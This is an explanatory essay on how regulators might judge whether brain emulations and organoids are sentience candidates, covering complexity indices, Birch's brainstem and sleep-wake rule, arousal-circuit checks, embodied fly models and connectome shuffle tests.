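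Several writers want to use the index on organoids. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* discusses a proposal by the bioethicist Andrea Lavazza and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini, who helped invent PCI, to look for signs of consciousness with it. *‘Consciousnessoids’* describes this method as more promising than recording an organoid's spontaneous activity, which could be interesting but not conclusive. The comparison with premature babies supports that view, because tissues can share a pattern of bursts and still differ in most other ways.

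*Beyond mimicry* proposes a version for digital systems. A tester would flip bits in a computer's internal registers, or randomly alter some of the numbers inside an AI model, and measure the complexity of what followed. The paper treats high, organised complexity as clear evidence of processing related to consciousness if it also increases with the difficulty of a task and predicts how well the system handles new problems. These extra conditions are needed because complexity alone is easy to find in software. For example, a hash function turns a file into a short code, and cryptographers design it so that changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code in no obvious pattern. This response is widespread, varied and perfectly repeatable. But the extra conditions concern ability, and a system might become better at a task without feeling anything.

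A tester can run an emulation twice from the same saved state, once with a pulse and once without, but treating every difference between the runs as an effect of the pulse can give far too high a score. In 2008 Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman added one spike to one neuron in a model with a million neurons, and within about half a second the firing across the whole model was different. A table of such differences would look almost random and would barely compress. To get a result comparable with the human ones, the tester would have to average over many pulses delivered at different moments, as clinicians do, so that only the consistent effects remain.

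### Does a human cut-off mean anything for a fly?

The cut-off of 0.31 is meaningful because people could report whether they had been conscious. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* points out that nearly all the theories behind such indicators rest on data from adults who can describe their experience. Flies and newborn babies can't do this, so nobody has been able to calibrate the index for either.

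The number also depends on how finely the tester divides the brain. Suppose the tester merges sites 1 and 2 and sites 3 and 4 in the table above, counting each pair as active if either site is. The varied response becomes 1110 and 0111, which divides into four words. The uniform response, merged in the same way, also has four, so the two responses are now equally complex, although the underlying activity has not changed. A fly model with 127,400 neurons could have a table with 127,400 rows or one with 50, and the human studies give no reason to prefer either. The 300 ms window may not suit a fly, whose brain is less than a millimetre across and can trigger an escape in a few milliseconds.

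The current fly model has no activity until someone stimulates it. A tester could send a pulse and compress the response, but the result would measure how far signals travel through an otherwise inactive network. The model has no waking or sleeping activity to compare that result with.

Comparing the emulation with the original animal would be much more useful than applying a fixed cut-off. In 2021 Arena and colleagues stimulated the cortex of rats and found that the response became less complex under general anaesthesia, as it does in people. In 2020 Muñoz and colleagues reported that a different measure of complexity, calculated from spontaneous activity, fell in flies given the anaesthetic isoflurane. When emulation teams record the animal before the scan, they could stimulate it both awake and anaesthetised. They could then apply the same pulse to the emulation, record from the same places,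 group the neurons in the same way, and see whether the emulation's response was closer to the awake or the anaesthetised one.

An outsider could check whether an emulation responds like an awake mouse or an anaesthetised one without relying on a number taken from human adults. An emulation that responds like the awake mouse would be a stronger candidate for experience, provided that awake mice have experiences and anaesthetised mice do not. That assumption is very likely true for mice but much less certain for flies, and a waking response from a fly emulation would not make it more certain.

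The method is less reliable for partial brains. A slice of cortex can respond as a waking brain does without being part of an awake animal, and so could a simulated patch of cortex. Some scientists also believe that simple experience can arise outside the cortex. If so, a model of the brainstem might have it even though its response to a pulse looks nothing like that of a waking cortex. A low score should therefore not exempt a partial model from review, and a waking response should carry more weight the more complete the emulation is.

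The test would also have to cover more than one configuration, because a small change in inhibition can turn a complex response into a simple one. A team could run its emulation in a low-complexity state during the inspection and change the setting afterwards, either deliberately or by accident while tuning the model for another purpose. An inspector should ask for the range of settings the team plans to use, test several values across it, and require a new test before the team goes outside it.

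## Is a sleep–wake cycle a better sign?

A researcher can switch a simulated brain from waking to sleeping activity by changing a setting. An animal's brain makes this change itself, using circuits in and around the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks working circuits of this kind are a reason to start taking precautions. He wrote his proposal for organoids, but it also covers artificial brainstems, so it could apply to some emulations.

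### The brainstem rule

*When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) proposes that an organoid is a *sentience candidate*, however small it is, if it grows a functioning brainstem, or sends nerve fibres into one, and that brainstem regulates arousal and leads to sleep–wake cycles. The brainstem must include its uppermost part, the midbrain, and an artificial equivalent would count too. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if its sentience is a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if researchers know enough about it to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions.

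Birch's argument in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) starts with brain death. Doctors may take organs from a registered donor whose brainstem has permanently stopped working, even if some of the cortex is still alive, because scientists with very different theories agree that such a person can no longer feel anything. The usual bedside tests, which look for coma, missing reflexes and the absence of any effort to breathe, are disputed because some injuries abolish the reflexes but spare the reticular activating system, the network that keeps the rest of the brain awake. Birch points out that both sides accept that consciousness ends when this network is lost, and disagree only about whether the tests detect the loss.

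Most current organoids are clusters of cortical cells with no brainstem, and Birch knows of none with a sleep–wake cycle. If living cortex without a brainstem is not enough for sentience in a patient, treating it as enough in an organoid would be inconsistent.

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that the upper brainstem produces a basic form of consciousness by bringing together what an animal senses, what it needs and what it could do next. Many other scientists place consciousness in the cortex and tend to think the brainstem only enables it, much as a power cable lets a computer run a program. On both views, a human brain whose brainstem has stopped working should have no experience.

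This does not yet show that a working brainstem is a reason for concern, since a brainstem that acts only as a power cable would do nothing on its own. Birch therefore appeals to theories like Merker's, which imply that a working midbrain may be sufficient for simple feelings. He thinks these theories have enough evidence that even people who doubt them should take them seriously when making policy. Someone who thinks consciousness arises in the cortex can therefore accept the rule without believing that the organoid feels anything.

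*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* calls some of the arguments that a midbrain can support experience without a cortex "overreaching" and says there is strong evidence that people need a cortex to have experiences. A reader who fully agreed would expect a false alarm whenever a system had a midbrain but no cortex. An organoid with both should still worry that reader, because its midbrain could activate its cortex.

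Birch suggests two possible responses when an organoid crosses the line. A government could ban the creation of that type of organoid, temporarily or indefinitely, while leaving other organoid research alone. Or it could allow the work after an ethical review like those for animal experiments, in which researchers would have to explain why they could not use a simpler organoid without a brainstem. He warns against assuming that an organoid is safe because it has no body to injure. People who have lost a limb can feel pain in it, so the brain's pain circuits can evidently become active without the usual input.

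### Evidence from patients

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cortex, often after a stroke, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem can remain intact. The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* says that children with this condition have a sleep–wake cycle. Merker joined an online group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 messages, and spent a week with five of the families in 2004. The children were awake and often alert. They smiled, laughed and cried, and they preferred familiar people, toys and tunes. Some made noise on purpose by kicking trinkets that hung within reach. Some had absence seizures, in which a child briefly becomes unreachable, and parents could easily tell when the child was "back".

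These children usually keep some remnants of cortex, which might explain their behaviour. Merker replies that they generally hear well even though the auditory cortex rarely survives, which is evidence that the brainstem can support responses to sound. He adds that they often see badly even though some visual cortex commonly survives, but this argument is weaker because, as he says, the condition can also damage the optic nerve. He also cites a girl, described in 1926, who smiled despite having no working brain tissue above the brainstem.

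None of this proves that the children feel pleasure or distress. They cannot describe their experiences, and circuits that produce a smile might work without any feeling. Merker's observations also come from a small group of families who had sought each other out. But the observations support Birch's decision not to require a cortex. Merker reports that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a child who is crying during a procedure. A rule that required a cortex would give the staff a reason to refuse.

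Patients in a vegetative state raise a different problem. After a severe brain injury, they come out of coma and sleep and wake again, but show no clear sign of voluntary behaviour. Kate Bainbridge was unresponsive for about five months at the age of 26, and her doctors presumed she was unconscious. After recovering, she wrote that having her airway suctioned had been frightening and painful, and that nobody had explained her feeding tube to her. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Birch also describes patients whom Adrian Owen's group asked, in a brain scanner, to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around a house for "no". Some gave clear answers. Specialists who review such diagnoses estimate that about 40% are wrong.

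If doctors had treated a sleep–wake cycle as a reason for caution, they would have given Bainbridge pain relief. The cycle was therefore a better precaution than voluntary behaviour, which missed her. But it cannot distinguish her from a patient who has the cycle and feels nothing, if such patients exist. It also shows what a brain can do over a day, not what it is experiencing at a given moment, since people dream while asleep.

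### How simulations fall asleep

In *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005), Hill and Tononi simulated parts of two visual areas and the regions of the thalamus connected to them. The model represented a cat's visual system and had about 65,000 neurons and 6 million connections, according to the Fields Institute's *Wakefulness and Sleep*. In its waking mode, the neurons fired irregularly and responded selectively to images. Hill and Tononi then increased the leak of potassium out of the cells. Potassium carries positive charge, so losing it moves a neuron's voltage further from its firing threshold. This change alone produced the slow waves of deep sleep. In a living brain, acetylcholine and other neuromodulators reduce the leak during waking, and their levels fall in deep sleep.

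Later models do much the same for a whole human cortex. In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) connected 68 regions according to brain scans. They varied the strength of adaptation, a current that builds up as a neuron fires and makes it harder for the neuron to fire again. With adaptation at zero, the regions were active out of step, with a main rhythm near 10 cycles per second, as in a person resting awake. At 60 picoamperes, the model produced slow waves. Each burst of activity built up enough adaptation to silence itself, and the adaptation then faded until random input started the next burst. Stimulation also produced more complex responses in the waking state than in the slow-wave state.

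Recordings from people provide some support for this mechanism. *Characterizing sleep stages through the complexity-weighted-entropy plane in human intracranial data* (de Lucas, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2025) examined the order of successive values in signals from electrodes inside the skulls of 65 epilepsy patients. Three values, for example, can come in six orders, such as lowest, highest, middle. The possible orders occurred more evenly during waking than in deep sleep, when a few of them dominated. Increasing adaptation in a whole-brain model also shifted its signals toward the deep-sleep pattern. This makes adaptation a plausible part of how people fall asleep, but the model and the recordings match only in the direction of the shift, which other mechanisms might also produce.

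None of these three models falls asleep by itself, because the modeller chooses the setting. Some programs simulate a whole night, but on a schedule. *Python/NEURON code for simulating biophysically realistic thalamocortical dynamics during sleep* describes a model that passes through waking, light sleep, deep sleep and rapid eye movement sleep as the program changes its levels of acetylcholine, histamine and GABA. According to the review *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels*, large models built from individual cells leave out the interaction between the body clock and the need for sleep. *Effects of Cholinergic Neuromodulation on Thalamocortical Rhythms During NREM Sleep* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2020) goes further by adding a population of simulated neurons that release acetylcholine. A complete arousal circuit would also have to control when these neurons fire.

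A cycle that arises inside a model is more interesting than one that a timer imposes, but it is not hard to produce. Let P be sleep pressure, which is roughly how tired the system is, and let t be the hours since it last woke up or fell asleep, when the pressure was P₀:

Awake: P = 1 − (1 − P₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: P = P₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

The system falls asleep when P rises to 0.62 and wakes when it drops to 0.09. This is a simplified version of the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély's 1982 model, without the body clock. With these numbers, the system stays awake for 15.9 hours and sleeps for 8.1. If kept awake for 24 hours, it sleeps about 50 minutes longer than usual, whereas a simple timer would wake it on schedule. The program regulates its own sleep and makes up for lost sleep, but it is as simple as the two equations that produced a gamma rhythm.

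Birch's description of an artificial brainstem is more demanding. The brainstem would have to register the body's needs and decide which is most urgent, coordinate a response, regulate arousal and support sleep–wake cycles. A timer does only the last of these. The two equations add a crude version of the first, with tiredness as the only need they represent.

Theories differ on whether the distinction between a generated cycle and an imposed one matters for experience. If the midbrain itself produces feelings, a cortex that switches state on a timer lacks the part that produces them. If the cortex produces feelings and the brainstem only keeps it awake, it should make no difference what keeps the cortex awake.

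Organoid researchers may soon face this problem. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project to establish sleep-like and wake-like states in cortical organoids and induce transitions between them. These organoids would have no brainstem, so the rule would apply only if the equipment controlling them did enough to count as an artificial brainstem.

### Flies, fish and worms

Many animals with tiny nervous systems sleep. Researchers usually count a fly as asleep once it has been still for five minutes, and flies that lose sleep make up for some of it later. Worms enter a sleep-like state before each moult, which a single neuron largely controls. In 2017 Nath and colleagues found a similar state in the upside-down jellyfish, which has no brain. The jellyfish pulse less often and respond more slowly at night, and they are less active the next day if something disturbs them during the night.

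Jellyfish sleep, which makes it hard to treat sleep alone as a sign of experience. Under Birch's rule, the brainstem is the reason for concern, and the sleep–wake cycle is mainly evidence that the brainstem works. The table compares his view of four animals with what the rule would imply for a complete emulation of each, if the emulation slept as the animal does.

| Animal | Birch's view of the animal | Would the rule cover its emulation? |
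|---|---|---|
| Adult mouse | Sentience candidate | Yes |
| Zebrafish larva | Investigation priority | Yes, if its midbrain circuits already work |
| Adult fruit fly | Sentience candidate | Only if another part of its brain counts as an equivalent |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Investigation priority | Probably not |

An investigation priority is a system that is not yet a sentience candidate but could become one after more research. Zebrafish larvae are in this group because nobody knows when the relevant midbrain circuits start to work. Birch suspects that the legal limit is too late, since larvae already show many of the adults' pain-related behaviours at five days. An emulation might help, because researchers could examine the copied circuits directly.

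The fly is harder to classify. It has no brainstem, but some scientists think its central complex does a similar job. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains their reasoning. Both the central complex and part of the vertebrate midbrain combine information from several senses, model the moving animal in its surroundings and guide its movements. If these functions are enough for experience in vertebrates, they should be enough in insects. This argument assumes that the midbrain theory is right and that the two structures are alike in the relevant ways, so it is weaker than the argument for fish, which have a midbrain. The current fly model would not meet the rule anyway, because it has no sleep–wake cycle.

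For emulated animals, Birch relies on behaviour rather than the brainstem rule. He would treat a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it reproduced the behaviour that makes the real animal a candidate. A fly emulation could therefore qualify without a brainstem, but it would need a real or simulated body to produce that behaviour.

### Models that the rule would miss

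The Fugaku model of the mouse cortex has no brainstem, so the sleep–wake rule would never apply to it, however accurate its cortex became. Birch expects such gaps, since he offers the rule as one sufficient reason for precautions, not the only one. But this gap matters more for emulations than for organoids. An organoid without a brainstem lacks the input that normally keeps a cortex awake, whereas a software team can keep a simulated cortex in a waking state indefinitely by adjusting one setting. His advice to prefer organoids without brainstems would then steer emulation teams towards the models that most worry theorists who locate consciousness in the cortex.

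The best repair is to add a second trigger for any emulation of most of a mammal's cortex that is run in a waking state, by whatever means. An inspector could identify that state by comparing the emulation's responses with those of the awake animal. The trigger should not apply to small patches. For decades, neuroscientists have kept slices of cortex alive without anyone seriously suggesting that the slices might suffer, and Birch thinks this is a reasonable starting point for tissue outside an animal. "Most of the cortex" is imprecise, so a regulator would have to choose a percentage.

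A builder could also include a complete brainstem but never let the emulation sleep. A literal reading of the rule would not cover this emulation, because it would have no sleep–wake cycle. That cannot be right, since the American student Randy Gardner remained sentient when he stayed awake for 11 days over the winter of 1963–64. A team might also avoid a cycle without meaning to. If it restores its emulation to the starting point after every simulated hour, no copy will run long enough to complete a cycle.

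The rule should therefore depend on whether the emulation contains circuits that can keep it awake, even if the team has switched them off or never lets it sleep. A sleep–wake cycle would be good evidence that the circuits work, but its absence would not exempt the emulation.

### Checking that arousal circuits work

A regulator would then need a way to tell whether simulated arousal circuits are functioning. Birch gives no procedure for this. The procedure below is an inference from the work described above, and nobody has tried it on an emulation.

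1. The team identifies the simulated cells that keep the network awake. If an outside clock or a fixed setting does this instead, the emulation has no functioning arousal circuit.
2. The inspector makes two copies of a saved state. Silencing the cells in a waking copy should produce lasting slow waves. Activating them in a sleeping copy, or in one that the inspector has silenced, should bring back waking activity. Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun did something similar in 1949, when they stimulated the brainstems of lightly anaesthetised cats and saw slow waves give way to the fast activity of waking.
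3. The inspector changes a bodily need and checks whether arousal changes as it would in the animal. Hungry flies, for example, sleep less. If the emulation has no body, the inspector can stimulate the neurons that would normally carry the hunger signal.

If the emulation can sleep, the inspector can also keep it awake and see whether it sleeps longer afterwards. Longer sleep would be useful supporting evidence, but the rule should not require it, because a team could then avoid the rule by removing the emulation's ability to sleep.

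Two inspectors with the same saved files should get the same results if they agree in advance on what counts as waking activity. But a programmer could write a very small network that passed every step, including the one about hunger. The procedure is therefore useful only for emulations that copy a real animal's arousal system, where it tests whether the copied circuits do what the originals do.

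The checks could cause distress if the emulation is sentient, particularly if the inspector simulates hunger. The inspector should keep changes mild and stop each run as soon as the result is clear. A team that already accepts that the emulation's arousal circuits work could skip the checks and go straight to review.

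## Does connecting an emulation to a body and a world matter?

Birch judges whether a fly emulation is a sentience candidate partly by its behaviour, and an emulation cannot behave without a body, real or simulated. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly with a model brain. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The system is a closed loop, in which the brain model's output moves the body and the resulting changes in what the body senses return to the model as input.

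A regulator could treat the loop between emulation, body and world as a landmark in itself, on the theory that experience depends on it. Or the regulator could ignore the loop and treat the fly's behaviour as evidence about the copied brain. These uses need different arguments, and the behaviour is surprisingly weak evidence.

### How the embodied fly works

The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints. Its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly, and a physics program calculates the forces on the virtual body. When the virtual fly's leg or proboscis touches sugar, Eon Systems' software stimulates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. When virtual dust collects on the fly, the software stimulates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.

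The brain model, the spiking network by Shiu and colleagues, then runs for 15 ms of simulated time. A spike in that model takes 1.8 ms to affect the next neuron, so a signal can cross about eight synapses before the body responds. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and another type triggers grooming. The motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. The body moves for 15 ms, and the cycle repeats, about 67 times per simulated second. Eon says this rate may be too slow for some behaviours.

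Controllers in the body, rather than the brain model, work out how to move the six legs, using programs trained to imitate how real flies walk. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into movement, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, and Eon simulated none of them.

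Eon acknowledges most of the system's limits. The team set by hand how strongly each virtual sensation drives the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron changes movement. The system reads only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups. The simulated visual activity barely affects what the simulated fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, so the simulated fly cannot become full or remember where the banana was. Eon also says the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

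The publicity was much bolder. The launch announcement, which Human Progress reposted, attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", and Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, was more cautious. He said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

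Preserving Hope argues that a script with three rules could replace the connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome.

An amateur's attempt to rebuild the fly adds to these doubts. Chemical Mind's *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes getting a version to shuffle forward on a laptop after about three days. The code was directly stimulating a type of neuron that makes flies walk, though the amateur at first thought the fly was walking towards sugar. This is one amateur's reading of an early version of the code, and Eon's finished system may work differently. Eon had not released the finished system's code, so outsiders could not check.

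### Flies that play video games

The complete map of a male fly's nervous system, published on 3 September 2026, could remove one of these weaknesses. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The map includes the nerve cord, connected to the brain through an intact neck, so a modeller can trace a signal from the eyes to the legs. Someone could in principle replace Eon's trained controllers with the fly's own circuits.

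Hobbyists with less ambitious aims acted first. Within days they were connecting the map to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes. In the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the software turns the resulting activity into game controls. When the player's character takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine cells, according to Gizmodo (2026). In the Mario project, Mario jumps about and keeps bumping into walls. Another fly played Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music.

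Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could check do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it was overtrained on one song and could not play others, so it hardly uses what it sees. Other projects train a flexible program to turn the connectome's activity into moves, and that program can account for most of the performance. Still others apply backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, through the connectome itself. Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in such cases because the training explains the success. He thinks getting a complete loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

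An inspector could test a loop in both directions. The first check is to change a movement command and see whether the next sensory signals change. The second is to replace the sensory signals with a recording from another run and see whether the behaviour changes. The Beat Saber fly would probably do poorly on the second check. Both checks are easy in software, so a closed loop does well on measurability, but a thermostat connected to a heater would also pass them.

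Some people online worried that the hobbyists were torturing flies. Mineault answers that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is probably right about the current ones, which lack most of what goes on in a living fly's brain, but how well they play video games has no bearing on whether they are conscious.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a model of a fly's body and taught the combination to walk. They did this to show how little such performances prove.

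The researchers began with the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses, and its sign on the chemical that the sending neuron releases. Like most of the worm's real neurons, the simulated neurons produced graded signals instead of spikes. The fly's body had 42 motors in its six legs and 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast these were changing.

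The team sent random mixtures of the sensor readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron does in a worm. A cell that detects chemicals in a living worm might therefore have been given information about the bend of a fly's knee. An artificial neural network compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converted those into commands for the legs. The team left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that here rewarded movements resembling those of real walking flies.

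The resulting creature, which the team calls a digital sphinx, walked very realistically, with its joints following the same paths as a real fly's and its legs moving in the right order. The simulated worm neurons became active in regular cycles because the stepping legs kept sending them rhythmic signals. But worms have no legs, and Brunton and colleagues say the model reveals nothing about either animal.

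They explain the success by comparing the worm's wiring to a reservoir, a fixed network that mixes its inputs in many different ways. A trained readout can pick out whichever mixtures are useful, so the network needs to produce varied activity but does not need to be wired correctly. Convincing behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a brain was copied accurately if a trained component sits between the brain and the body, since that component can make up for almost any error in the copy.

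Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could work as well as the worm's, but they did not try one. In comments published with the paper, a reviewer asked them to. Other reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm, and that the approach might fail for a harder behaviour such as navigating by sight. One asked how the team would have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had not built it to be.

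In The Transmitter's report, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests connecting the model's neurons at random and checking whether it still produces the same behaviour.

### Shuffling the connectome

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes two of several ways to do this. One keeps the number of neurons and connections and places almost all the connections at random. The other, degree-preserving rewiring, swaps the targets of two connections at a time. If neuron a connects to b, and c connects to d, the swap connects a to d and c to b. Many such swaps scramble the circuit, but every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections.

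The original fly brain model passed a test of this kind, since sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled weights. That model had no trained component that could compensate for the shuffling. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran the comparison on a system with trained components. They used the fly's wiring as the fixed part of a controller for a simulated body, then trained the controller to walk and turn. They gave the same training to a degree-preserving rewiring, a random network, and an ordinary artificial network not based on any brain. The table gives the average error in the direction of the fly's body, in degrees.

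| Controller | Walking straight, slowest test | Turning, hardest test |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The real wiring clearly helped, and the random network failed on the hardest turn. But the rewired brain could still walk, and on that turn it did about as well as the ordinary network. Someone who saw only a video of the rewired fly walking straight could easily mistake it for a successful copy.

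There is another reason to doubt that good walking proves a copy is accurate. The trained fly walked well even though Jin and colleagues classed glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, whereas Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory. The two models therefore disagree about the effect of a large number of synapses, and they cannot both be right about most of them.

A smaller circuit shows that the amount of shuffling also matters. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Yad on the fly's internal compass, using 434 neurons from the male map. After training, the real wiring remembered a heading with a typical error of 1.7 degrees. That was better than 29 of 30 random rewirings but only 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones. A simple formula gives the probability that a network with no real advantage would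 rank at least this high:

probability = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of shuffled networks, and k is the number that do at least as well as the real one. The result is 2/31 (about 6.5%) for the random rewirings and 7/31 (about 23%) for the degree-preserving shuffles, so the experiment did not show that the real wiring was better than a degree-preserving shuffle. In a test of tracking turns, with the turning signal spread evenly over the relevant input neurons, all 30 degree-preserving networks did better than the real one.

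Networks with 25–60% of the possible swaps made remembered a heading worse than fully shuffled ones. Moderate shuffling seems to break the original compass without replacing it, while heavy shuffling seems to create a crude substitute that works for short periods. A team could therefore make its connectome look essential by comparing it with partly shuffled networks.

The result of comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring can even reverse depending on what the shuffle preserves. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, let simulated foragers evolve for 600 generations, some with a compressed version of the fly's wiring and others with shuffled versions. By the end, the foragers with standard shuffles were fitter than those with the real wiring. Park found that the shuffles had created shortcuts from the smell receptors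 to the descending neurons. Only 0.012% of the receptors' output goes straight to those neurons in the real wiring, but almost 11% did in the shuffled versions, and reacting quickly to smells was useful in the simulated world.

Park then shuffled only the interior of the network, leaving in place every connection from a sensory neuron or to a descending neuron. The shuffled foragers' advantage, averaged over the four simulated worlds, almost disappeared. When Park rewired the real connectome to include a shortcut from smell to movement, its fitness rose in all ten repetitions. The standard shuffle had mostly tested whether that shortcut was useful, which is not what someone checking a brain copy needs to know.

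### How a gate could use the test

A gate could require a team to run a shuffle test before anyone treats an emulation's behaviour as evidence that it works like the original. The team would name the behaviours, the scoring and the comparisons in advance. The comparisons should include a full degree-preserving shuffle of the network that leaves the sensory and motor connections in place, and a simple script like Preserving Hope's. The script takes little work to write and would have immediately exposed the main weakness of Eon's demonstration.

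Each comparison network also needs its own training, from scratch and for as long as the original. If an inspector shuffled the worm's wiring in the finished sphinx and changed nothing else, the sphinx would probably fall over, because its readout was trained on the original network's activity. The inspector might then conclude that the worm's wiring was essential, even though the sphinx might have walked just as well with the shuffled wiring and a retrained readout.

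The inspector should shuffle the brain and the nerve cord separately. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord and their connections to the rest of the body. Most of the neurons that drive a body part get their strongest sensory input from that part, and central brain regions have only a weak influence on these local loops. These estimates come from simulating how signals spread through the map, so experiments may revise them. If the estimates are right, an emulation with an accurate nerve cord could walk quite well even with a badly copied brain. The inspector would learn more about the brain from a task that depends on it, such as choosing between two foods based on what the fly has recently eaten.

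The scoring needs similar care, because a score based on total activity could miss what the copied wiring contributes. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compares the brain of a fly larva with 1,000 rewirings that keep each neuron's number of connections and total output strength. Those features determine the overall size of the network's response, but the exact wiring determines where each input goes.

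A proper test can take a lot of computation. Under the formula for the compass experiment, a team needs at least 99 shuffled networks to get the probability down to 1%, even if the real wiring beats every one of them. Training 99 extra controllers may be feasible for a fly, but for a whole mouse brain it would multiply an already enormous amount of computation. A regulator could accept fewer comparisons for large brains, or accept tests of separate circuits instead.

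If the behaviour stays the same when the wiring is shuffled, reviewers should stop treating it as evidence about the copied brain. They should not conclude that the emulation feels nothing. A script could replace Eon's brain model without changing the video, but that does not show what happens inside the brain model. If the behaviour depends on the original wiring, the emulation is more likely to be an accurate copy, and Sandberg's principle applies more strongly.

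### Does experience need a body?

Several traditions in philosophy and psychology hold that a brain with no body could not have experiences, or at least not ordinary ones. In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that seeing is something an animal does, not a picture that forms in its brain. On their account, seeing a cup means knowing, in practice, how the view would change if the viewer moved their head or reached out, and a system that never acts has no such knowledge to use.

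Other arguments start from the body's need to stay alive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that feelings begin as the brain's record of the state of the body, such as its temperature, hunger and injuries. On his view, a brain with no body to regulate has nothing for its feelings to be about. In 2011 the philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli argued that any equipment able to keep a brain alive in a vat, as in the well-known thought experiment, would have to supply the brain and respond to it so precisely that the equipment would amount to a substitute body.

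These views have different implications for Eon's fly. If experience depends on how sensations change with movement, a virtual body could be enough, and a better version of Eon's loop would make experience more likely. If it depends on having a body that must keep itself alive, the virtual fly is hardly more likely to have experience than a brain model without a body, because it cannot starve, overheat or die of its injuries. A regulator who wanted to make embodiment a condition for oversight would have to decide which kind of body counts.

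The main evidence against such a condition comes from people whose experience evidently continued when they couldn't act on the world. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, a drug that blocks signals from nerves to muscles, while they kept him breathing. He was awake throughout and afterwards described what had happened. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain, patients can lose nearly all movement and much of their sensation for weeks. Some later describe vivid dreams and hallucinations from that time.

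Dreaming shows that experience can also continue with little sensory input. During rapid eye movement sleep, the brain responds little to the senses and blocks most movement, yet people often wake from it with detailed stories of seeing, running and talking. But the dreamer's brain still exchanges signals with the heart, lungs and gut, and it learned to see and run by using a body. Dreams therefore refute the claim that experience needs a working loop with the outside world, but leave open whether it needs some connection with a body, or a past with one.

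In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) define an *island of awareness* as a conscious state that sensory input does not shape and that the system cannot express through movement. Their possible examples include a brain kept alive outside the skull, a neural organoid, and the cortex disconnected in a hemispherotomy. In this operation, surgeons treating a child with severe epilepsy disconnect all or much of one hemisphere but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The child goes on living with the other hemisphere, and the disconnected one has no way to report any experience it might have.

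Brain scans give some reason to take that possibility seriously. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* reports that disconnected tissue keeps a pattern of coordinated activity common in people at rest. But similar patterns persist in coma and under general anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of experience.

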